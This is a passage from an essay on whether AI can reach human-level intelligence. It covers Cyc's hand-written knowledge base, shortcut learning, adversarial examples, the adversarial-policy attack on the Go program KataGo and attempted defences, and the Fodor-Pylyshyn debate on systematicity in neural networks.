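Logicians have a partial remedy in nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. In ordinary deduction, adding facts can only add conclusions. McCarthy's version, which he outlined in *Common Sense Reasoning*, assumes that there are no more exceptions than the known facts require. A simple form of it works like this:

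- The rule: if *x* is a bird and *x* is not abnormal, then *x* can fly.
- The facts: Tweety is a bird. Nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal, so the program concludes that Tweety can fly.
- Two new facts: penguins are abnormal in this respect, and Tweety is a penguin. The program withdraws its conclusion without anyone having to rewrite the rule.

The logic determines how to use exceptions, so the builder doesn't have to list every one inside every rule. But somebody still has to add exceptions, such as the fact that penguins can't fly, to the database.

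In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Giving a patient penicillin may kill bacteria, but it doesn't alter her blood group, her address or the colour of the walls. People take this for granted. In a straightforward logical description, though, a program can't conclude that her blood group is still the same unless a statement implies it. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a builder could need nearly 100,000 statements about what doesn't change.

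The obvious solution is a default that everything stays as it was unless something changes it. Logicians later found compact ways to express this for simple, well-defined actions. In the cholera case, however, the default is dangerous if the program has no account of the disease, because it would treat the patient's condition as stable while he waits two weeks for the drug to work. The default is safe only if the program already contains the relevant causes of change, which its builders had left out.

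### Bounded and unbounded situations

MYCIN could succeed with antibiotics and still give bad advice about cholera because people had decided in advance which facts it would consider. McCarthy called this a "bounded informatic situation", and a game of chess is another example. In a "common sense informatic situation", people have not settled the relevant facts in advance. The student in his barometer example who bargains with the janitor has left the bounded situation that the examiner had in mind.

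MYCIN's builders similarly recommended their method for "closed world" problems, where a vocabulary small enough to write down covers everything that can come up. The problems should also involve explaining a single snapshot of data, which rules out monitoring a patient who is getting worse.

In use, the doctor made up for the difference between the two situations. McCarthy told his audience in 1984 that "the physician is supposed to supply the common sense", and he thought it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. An audience member suggested that patients are safe if at least two of the three parties (the program, the doctor and the patient) have common sense. That may well be good enough for a medical tool, but it doesn't help towards human-level AI, because the definition requires unaided machines to do the work.

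### The cost of getting rules out of experts

If a program needs far more knowledge, somebody has to supply it. Builders of expert systems called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. MYCIN grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978, and each rule required getting knowledge from a specialist and putting it into a form the program could use. Specialists often disagree, and they can't always say how they reach a judgement. MYCIN's builders wanted to record the likelihood of an infection separately from the harm of leaving it untreated, but the experts could not or would not supply so many numbers, so the certainty factors combined the two.

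Writing expert knowledge as rules loses much of it, even when the experts cooperate. MYCIN stored all kinds of connection in the same form. Being gram-negative is part of the definition of *E. coli*, and streptomycin can cause deafness, but a link between left-handedness and *E. coli* infection might be an accident of one hospital's records. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists connections like these and observes that rules alone do not distinguish them. A doctor who moves to another hospital knows which connections still apply there, but the program has no basis for choosing.

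The rules also need continual revision. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted thought MYCIN would be fit for sale if somebody kept it up to date with new drugs, tests and diseases. In the 1980s, Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, one of the great commercial successes of the method, to check customers' orders and work out which components each computer needed. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to keep revising them as new products came out, even though the company had designed every part the rules described. Rules for common sense would have to cover a far larger subject, without a designer to consult.

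### Cyc and the plan to write down common sense

Lenat thought a much larger store of knowledge would solve both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In 1984 he began Cyc, which he later compared to an expert system whose field is all everyday objects and actions. Cyc is the most direct test so far of whether adding more rules solves these problems.

The plan that Lenat and his colleagues published in 1985 rested on two expectations. The first was that a program could fall back on general knowledge when its specialised rules did not cover a case, as a person does. Their example was the rule about the patient who answers yes. Cyc would link "asked in an interview" to its general concepts of asking, communicating and remembering. Those concepts have conditions: the listener must understand, the speaker must want to convey the truth, and the memory must be accurate. By negating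 each condition, Cyc could generate exceptions to the medical rule that a doctor would otherwise have to list. This was an illustration, not a trial on real cases, and Lenat conceded that one could always look a level deeper and find more exceptions. The approach is still a serious answer to the qualification problem, because a few facts about communication would supply exceptions to thousands of rules.

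Second, the team expected entering knowledge to get easier as the store grew. Someone adding an article on one metal alloy could copy the entry for a similar one and change what differed. The team would first encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, together with everything the writers had assumed their readers knew. They expected to uncover most common sense at this stage. From 1988 to 1993, 10 to 50 people would then add the other 99 percent, about 30,000 articles. If all went well, other expert systems could connect to Cyc in the middle and late 1990s.

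The team's first article, a few lines on coke (the fuel), showed how much a writer leaves out. The reader has to know that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that people would make coke from coal only if it were worth more than what went into it. Explaining one such fact can require others, but the team reported that this chain soon ended in basic facts about human motives, money and everyday physics.

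By 1995 the Cyc project had taken a person-century of work. It had a million axioms, such as that you must be awake to eat, which drew on about 100,000 concepts. Lenat warned against reading much into these totals, because a single rule could replace a million statements. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and instead of listing statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons" for every pair, it used one rule that different occupations are usually independent of each other.

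The team had to change the design as the system grew. They had begun with numerical certainty factors, as in MYCIN, but found them unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They now treated most statements as true by default and had the program weigh arguments for and against them. They also had to sort statements into contexts. For example, you can normally see people's noses and not their hearts, but this isn't true in an operating theatre. Contexts keep such statements from contradicting one another, but the program must work out which context it is in each time.

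### Forecasts and results

Lenat's 1995 article explained why he had chosen to enter Cyc's knowledge by hand. A program can't tell whether "they" means the police or the demonstrators in a sentence about an arrest unless it already knows something about both. So, he argued, machines could not learn much from text until people had given them a large stock of knowledge. He expected a million axioms to "prime the pump", and from the mid-1990s Cyc would increasingly acquire knowledge by reading and machine learning. He thought the project was approaching that point and had very high hopes for the next ten years. Some modest prototypes worked, including one that searched databases for impossible entries, such as employees hired before they were born. Work on most of the applications he described had not started.

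Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in April 1994 with a list of everyday questions and found large gaps in what Cyc could answer. One visit is weak evidence, and Cyc grew a great deal afterwards, but an outsider's questions test brittleness better than demonstrations the builders prepared.

Two decades later, Cyc's developers were still describing what it would soon do. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company Lucid was selling applications of Cyc and talking to banks. Lucid had worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that finds patients for clinical studies and explains its selections. A doctor could type a request for patients with a bacterial infection after a particular heart operation. This was useful work of the kind expert systems do well, but it required people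 to add new medical knowledge and build a new interface, so thirty years of general knowledge had not removed the bottleneck for the next specialised task.

*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that put Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions, its cost at $200 million and its labour at 2,000 person-years. These figures can be used to check the expectation that entering knowledge would get easier. In 1995 the project had produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year. Over its whole life it produced about 15,000, only 50% more, after the store had grown thirtyfold. The comparison is crude because the later labour presumably includes people who were building applications, which makes the rate look too low, and some of the later assertions may not have been written by hand, which makes it look too high. Even so, a system that had begun to learn mostly by itself should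 have increased the rate much more.

### Whether Cyc refutes the method

Liu judges Cyc a failure because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Lenat did not accept that the approach had failed. According to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*, he believed it gave a more logical and nuanced understanding of the world than machine learning, and he hoped for a system that combined Cyc with large language models.

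In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), one of Lenat's last papers, he and Gary Marcus argued that language models produce plausible text that may be false, while Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each premise came from. Cyc could therefore check a model's claims or supply it with true statements, and the model could propose new statements for Cyc. Critics have long objected that inference is hopelessly slow in a logic rich enough to express whatever people can say in English. Lenat and Marcus replied that Cyc could reason in such a logic fast enough for practical use.

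These claims are hard to assess because outsiders could seldom test the system. Liu says the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse, and sees no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. The secrecy slightly weakens the case on both sides, since public results cannot show how well the full system reasoned. But its owners had strong commercial reasons to publish a striking success if they had one. Their ambitions for Cyc also shrank considerably, from a 1985 proposal to make it the foundation on which machines would learn to read to a 2023 proposal to have it check and correct a machine that had learned to read without it.

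Language models also undermine the argument for starting with hand-written knowledge. Lenat was right that understanding a sentence about police and demonstrators takes knowledge of the world, and Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a great deal of it. But it was a mistake to think that people had to write it down first. Language models learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from ordinary text without first being given a million axioms, though their common sense may still have gaps.

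Cyc's record refutes the forecast that about a million well-chosen axioms would let a machine go on to learn the rest, since thirty times as many did not. It can't refute the looser claim that some number of rules would be enough, because that claim never names a number. Cyc was also one company's project, with one leader and one style of logic, so it did not test every possible way of writing rules. But it had more time and labour than any rival is likely to get, and its builders were willing to replace large parts of the design when these did not work. Anyone who proposes to write the rules by hand again needs to explain what they would do differently, beyond adding more rules.

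The case against rules is much weaker when they are one component of a larger system than when they are meant to be the whole system, as in Cyc. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine works because geometry is a bounded domain, in which a few rules cover everything that can happen.

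## Why neural networks fail outside their training data

Neural networks avoid the bottleneck that slowed Cyc because they learn from examples. But those examples limit them, much as the choice of rules limits an expert system.

### What a good test score promises

Suppose a bank trains a network to spot card fraud in last year's purchases. It keeps 10,000 randomly chosen purchases out of the training, runs the finished network on them and finds that 2 percent of the answers are wrong. If the purchases are independent samples from one source, a standard statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate for that source within

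√(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of the measured rate, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *n* is the number of test cases. For *n* = 10,000 and *δ* = 0.05, this comes to 0.014. The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that the network would get no more than 3.4 percent of purchases like last year's wrong.

This guarantee applies to the average error rate. If the overall error rate is *e* and one kind of purchase makes up a share *s* of all purchases, the error rate on that kind can be as high as *e*/*s*, or 100 percent if *s* is smaller than *e*. A network with an overall error rate of 2 percent could be wrong about every purchase at a petrol station if fewer than 2 in 100 purchases happen there.

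A test score also stops being a guarantee when the source of the data changes, though the network may still perform well. If thieves adopt new methods in January, a fraud detector's score on last year's purchases no longer limits how high its error rate could be. Researchers call this kind of difference between the training data and the data a network handles in use a distribution shift.

### Shortcuts

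*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of neural networks to shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual tests but fail under harder conditions. Networks often learn these rules during training.

For example, a collection might contain 500 photographs of cows, 95 percent of them on grass, and 500 of camels, 95 percent of them on sand. A network that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 950 of the 1,000 right. In a new collection of the same size, with 95 percent of the cows on sand and 95 percent of the camels on grass, it gets 50 right. Its accuracy equals the share of animals on their usual background, so it falls from 95 percent to 5 percent even though the animals themselves look the same.

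Training can easily produce such a network, because the colour of the ground is simpler to detect than the outline of a camel, which changes with distance and angle. Once the network relies on colour, only 50 of the 1,000 pictures still produce a large error and push the weights towards detecting the animal's shape. A big network may just memorise those 50. Testing the network on held-back photographs does not expose the problem, because they have the same backgrounds in the same proportions.

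Researchers have found this fault in real networks. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises experiments in which networks labelled the same object differently in different surroundings, and others that suggest networks may rely on background or texture. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint to navigate.

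Developers have to know that the background matters before they can fix the problem by adding pictures of cows on sand. A real collection of photographs also contains many other coincidences of lighting, camera and season. Builders of expert systems had the same difficulty identifying missing rules.

### Image recognition on unfamiliar pictures

For years researchers compared image networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues gathered new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed, so the progress measured on the old test was real. The same year, Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects from odd angles and in unexpected rooms. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points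 on these photographs.

CLIP, a 2021 network from OpenAI, did much better. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and their captions, and compared it with an older network trained on ImageNet itself.

| Test pictures | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |
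| Photographs that had defeated an earlier network | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference because its photographs were chosen to fool a network very similar to the older one. Even so, the two networks scored equally on the standard test, though one was far more robust.

CLIP may have succeeded because it had learned a more general idea of what a chair is, or because its training data included so many sketches and odd angles that these were already familiar. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second explanation by training CLIP models only on natural photographs. A significant part of the models' success on drawings and paintings disappeared.

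For many uses, the reason for the improvement hardly matters. A company that wants to recognise sketches, for example, can train on sketches. But the incapacity argument is about situations that nobody has collected examples of, and CLIP's results on those are less encouraging than the table suggests.

### Adversarial examples

Networks can fail in far stranger ways when someone sets out to mislead them, which nobody did with the cow photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network make a mistake.

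The standard explanation begins with a very simple classifier that multiplies each input *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results:

*score* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*

An attacker may change each input by at most *ε*. To raise the score as much as possible, he adds *ε* wherever the weight is positive and subtracts *ε* wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes in the same direction, and the score rises by

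*ε* · (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*wₙ*|).

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the average absolute weight is 0.01 and *ε* is 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale and too small to see. Changing every number by *ε* in the direction that raises the score then raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢᶜᵒʳᵉ), this is enough to move the probability of "camel" from 5 percent (a score of −3) to 95 percent (a score of 2.9). Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If the weights were equal in size, such changes would typically shift the score by only about 0.015, which is why ordinary camera noise does little harm.

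In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear over small distances for the argument to apply. The attacker calculates how the score would change with each input, using the same method that training uses for the weights. In the best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after an invisible change.

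The argument assumes that weights do not shrink as the number of inputs grows. If doubling the inputs halved the average weight, the total shift would stay the same. So the argument explains how a network can be vulnerable but doesn't prove that every network must be. *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) attributes both adversarial examples and failures under distribution shift to shortcut learning, since a network that relies on faint patterns people ignore will also go wrong when an attacker changes only those patterns.

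The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the computer looks for the small change to a training picture that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. This works only partly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent accuracy under attack on a test of tiny pictures in ten categories, where accuracy on unaltered pictures is close to 100 percent. They estimated that with more computing power this figure would rise slowly and level off near 90 percent. People also scored about 90 percent on the altered pictures, because some alterations had made the original object unrecognisable.

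More computing power therefore does improve robustness on this test, but a very large amount is needed. At the end of 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still described image classifiers as sensitive to such attacks, though it relied on earlier studies. In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) similarly say that language and reasoning models can perform worse after small changes to a task that would not trouble a person.

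### Go from McCarthy to AlphaGo

The board game Go leaves much less room than photographs do for argument about the right answer and whether the comparison with people is fair. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The rules cover everything that can happen, and nobody disputes who has won.

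In 2007 McCarthy wrote that Go programs were "very bad players" despite considerable effort. He thought this was because a Go player has to divide a position mentally into parts, analyse each part separately and then work out how they interact. Chess programs used sheer computation instead. McCarthy called the failure in Go a "scandalous weakness" and expected AI research to overcome it sooner or later.

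SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, explains why the method that had worked in chess did not carry over to Go. A Go player has around 250 possible moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess. A chess program can also roughly estimate who is ahead by counting the pieces, but Go stones are all worth the same, and who is ahead depends on which groups survive.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks to deal with these problems. The first learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players to predict where a person would move. The second learned from games the program had played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. A search program then looked ahead, using the first network to pick promising moves and the second, together with quick simulated games, to evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaGo examined roughly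 a thousand times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue did in its 1997 chess match against the world champion.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and that the engineers put the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, also points out that AlphaGo was built from fairly standard components.

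McCarthy was right that the weakness would not last, but nobody overcame it by working out how people divide up a position and writing that into a program. The networks may have learned to divide positions in a similar way or found another way to play well. For six years, it was easy to think it no longer mattered which they had done.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that works much like AlphaGo but learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a strategy that would beat it. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any person and had trained against an opponent that was trying to win.

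Researchers trained a second program, the attacker, on games against fixed copies of KataGo. It began with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. While looking ahead, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked almost every time when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and they trained another attacker after this one lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

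The new attacker found a much deeper flaw. It leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Its estimated chance of winning is typically above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo looked at 4,096 continuations per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo looked at 10 million continuations, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

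Amateurs beat the attacker at Go, so its wins against KataGo come from a particular weakness in KataGo, not from greater skill. People can exploit the weakness too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

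In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He received two extra stones in each game, a head start that Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values at roughly 18 points. Before the match, Shin had called it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The press accounts describe ordinary strong play by both sides, without the ring trick. Shin needed a head start to win this way, whereas a weaker player had used the trick to beat an earlier version of KataGo even after giving the program a head start.

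This is brittleness in almost exactly McCarthy's sense, including the lack of warning. The program also fails at a task close to the one he named in 2007, judging whether one part of the board is safe. KataGo does make such local judgements, because its training includes predicting which player will own each point. But it seems to have learned a method that fails when a group forms a ring.

### Attempts at a defence

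In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from ring positions. The existing attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo using a slight variation of the same trick.

Several of the same researchers then examined defences more thoroughly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three:

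- **More training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers had continued to add them, and Tseng and colleagues tested the results. A new attack of the same kind won 65 percent of games against the version from December 2023. When KataGo searched 16 times further, this fell to 27 percent, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. KataGo became good at beating every attacker it had already met, but the next one beat it again.
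- **A different kind of network.** KataGo, like the other leading programs, used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's main developer suspected that such a network judges a group's safety by a local method that fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly.

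| Version attacked | Continuations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| After five months of ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| After a year (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| After a year and a half (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

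The rows involve different attackers, some trained much more than others, so small differences mean little. But the defences made attacks harder. For instance, a fresh attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 continuations per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

The transformer result rules out the simplest explanation, that convolutional networks alone cause the failure. The comparison is imperfect because the transformer program was weaker than KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that it was "just shy of superhuman". Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that plays only against itself may rarely produce large rings, so it can misjudge most of them without losing noticeably more of its training games. This is the same as the petrol-station problem, with ring positions as the rare cases.

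It is harder to explain why extra training on rings did not solve the problem. The attacks that succeeded after each defence differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People find all of them about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. It apparently did not learn the general rule that a ring dies like any other group when the last empty point next to it is filled. Results from Go alone cannot settle whether neural networks can learn such rules at all.

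In August 2026 the KataGo project switched its main training run to transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. Earlier gains in average strength did not remove the flaw, so there is little reason to assume that this one has.

### Whether blind spots rule out human-level AI

KataGo gives critics good evidence for the second premise of the incapacity argument, that current methods lack something people have. Tseng and colleagues stress that Go should have been an easy case, because the program was superhuman, there were few legal moves, and the attack to defend against was known. If robustness is hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder to achieve in self-driving cars on public roads.

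The first premise is harder to defend, because people have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. The patterns that fool networks also have some effect on people. In a 2023 experiment, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of very slightly altered photographs and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One photograph had been altered so that a network would classify it as a cat, and people picked that one more often than chance would predict. The effect was small, and the alterations did not make anyone mistake a vase for a cat. But since people have blind spots, an AI does not have to be free of them to reach human-level intelligence.

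The way researchers find these failures also makes the comparison with humans unfair. The attacker played against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and could check in advance how its network would respond to any move. Nobody can test a human grandmaster this way over millions of games. Such a test might well reveal a losing habit that the grandmaster had never noticed. KataGo had been in wide public use for about three years before the researchers exposed the ring problem, so the flaw was not easy to find through ordinary play.

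This reply is only partly convincing, since people could use the trick once they had seen it. A person who loses to it can also learn from the defeat. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to explain to a novice how to avoid the ring attack, whereas KataGo still fell for variations after a year and a half of extra training. The critic therefore has a stronger argument in claiming that networks lack the ability to correct a blind spot quickly. People rely on this ability at work, particularly where someone is trying to deceive them. A fraud-detection network that thieves can fool repeatedly in the same way does the job worse than a clerk who catches on after the second time, even if the network makes fewer mistakes on an ordinary day.

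The third premise is that extending current methods will not help. On images, wider training data and adversarial training have both produced large gains, which is evidence against this premise. In Go, more search and more defensive training have both made attacks harder. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo too hard to exploit in practice. The effort so far has been modest, with ring positions making up at most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's ordinary training games.

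In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend ways to generate many different attacks with less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't have to train an attacker before searching for situations where a program fails. Tseng and colleagues also recommend training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of the same program. Engineers could also give a Go program hand-written rules for judging groups, much as a single rule ended the passing trick. All of these would count as extensions of current methods on the broader readings.

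The evidence from perception and games therefore suggests that becoming very good on average does not by itself make a system robust, though many people expect it to. KataGo was already far better than any person when a player with a nine-stone disadvantage beat it. This evidence does not show that neural networks cannot be made robust, because nobody has yet tried most of the known remedies on a large scale.

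## Whether neural networks can learn and apply general rules

KataGo kept losing to new versions of the ring attack, apparently because it had learned about particular rings instead of a general rule. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing in the late 1980s about whether a network can learn general rules. They were mainly concerned with the human mind, which connectionists (supporters of neural networks as models of thought) believed worked without rules or symbols.

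### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The best-known attack on connectionism came from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so the mind must work with structured symbols.
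3. A network has no structured symbols unless it is running a symbolic system.
4. A network that runs a symbolic system shows at most how the brain's hardware might carry out symbolic thinking. It is not a rival theory of thought.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also prepared to bet that animals have no such gaps, so that an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

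To support the third premise, they described a network with one unit for "P and Q" and another for "P and Q and R". The labels help the reader, but the units themselves have no parts in common. A network might therefore infer P from one and not from the other. It could just as easily make the inference depend on something irrelevant, such as the day it acquired the premise.

*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to one. Only the first half matters to an engineer, because a network that had learned to run a symbolic system would still be a network, and perhaps a good route to human-level AI, even if it gave psychologists no alternative to a language of thought. For the incapacity argument, the important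 question is whether training can produce the structure.

### The connectionists' replies

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, doubted that people can build and understand sentences without limit. "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is grammatical, but hardly anyone can follow it. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and pointed out that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also packs one clause inside another. Their argument from systematicity doesn't depend on an unlimited ability, since it applies even to short sentences such as "John loves the girl."

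Paul Smolensky, another connectionist, questioned whether thoughts have fixed parts. He argued that a network would represent coffee differently in a can, on a tree and in a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower" means the same thing each time. Their argument was stronger than Smolensky's, because merely similar meanings wouldn't guarantee the conclusion.

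The connectionists had a stronger reply to the third premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that many connectionists had already tried to give networks structured representations. Smolensky (1990) proposed one general method in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The method represents each thing and each role as a list of numbers, multiplies every number for the thing by every number for its role, and adds together the results for all the pairs of things and roles.

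Suppose John is (1, 0), the girl is (0, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). "John loves the girl" then gives four units the activities 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6, while "the girl loves John" gives them 0.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. To find the lover in the first sentence, the network multiplies each pair of activities by the numbers for the lover role and adds the products. The first pair gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the second gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is John. Both thoughts use the same parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had required. But Smolensky designed this scheme, and a network would still have to learn to use it.

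Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, also found a logical flaw in the argument against networks. The argument made no exception for networks that run a symbolic system, so if it worked, it would prove that even those networks could not represent structured thoughts, which everyone agreed they could. Chalmers traced the mistake to the argument's example, in which a single unit represented each thought, because a pattern spread over many units can vary with a word's place in the sentence.

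Chalmers also trained a neural network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" into 13 numbers and unpack them again. He trained a second network to turn the numbers for a sentence into those for its passive version, "Michael is loved by John". After training on 75 pairs of sentences, the second network got all 50 remaining pairs right. It did this without unpacking the sentences, so Chalmers denied that it was merely implementing a symbolic program.

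This was an easy test because the compressing network had already trained on every sentence, including the test sentences, and the names were almost certainly familiar in each position. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) described it as generally unclear whether such models met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had meanwhile asked for more than a systematic network. They argued that connectionism did not explain why systematicity is a law of human thought, because a designer could just as easily wire up an unsystematic network. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. In his view, connectionists needed to explain why normal development produces systematic brains, and he admitted that they could not yet do so.

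### Marcus's copying experiment

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) accepted that a network with suitable weights could represent the rules he had in mind, and asked what networks learn from examples. His simplest task was to copy a ten-digit binary number, using a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and ten units in between. The network learned to do this when he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers.

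He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When he tested it on odd numbers, it changed the final 1 to a 0. Adding units or layers, or changing the learning rate or the order of examples, made no difference. In informal tests with a five-digit version, adults consistently copied the final 1.

The reason lies in the training formula. The weight from a unit with activity *a* to an output unit changes by

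Δ*w* = *η* · (*t* − *o*) · *o*(1 − *o*) · *a*

where *o* is the output, *t* is the correct value and *η* is the step size, as before. This causes two problems:

- **The last input.** The formulas for weights nearer the input also contain the activity of the sending unit. For even numbers, the last input is always 0, so every change to its weights is 0 too. They keep the random values they started with.
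- **The last output.** Its correct value is always 0, so every example pushes it down. If *o* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *η* = 0.1, the weight changes by 0.1 × (−0.5) × 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.01. After enough steps, the output stays near 0 almost regardless of the input.

The formula for the tenth output's weights does not include the other nine outputs, so even if they have all learned to copy, that doesn't help the tenth. Marcus called this "training independence".

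The network's answer was reasonable, because "copy the number" and "copy the first nine digits and write 0" fit the even numbers equally well. Marcus accepted that neither rule is logically better, but argued that people choose the first while these networks choose the second.

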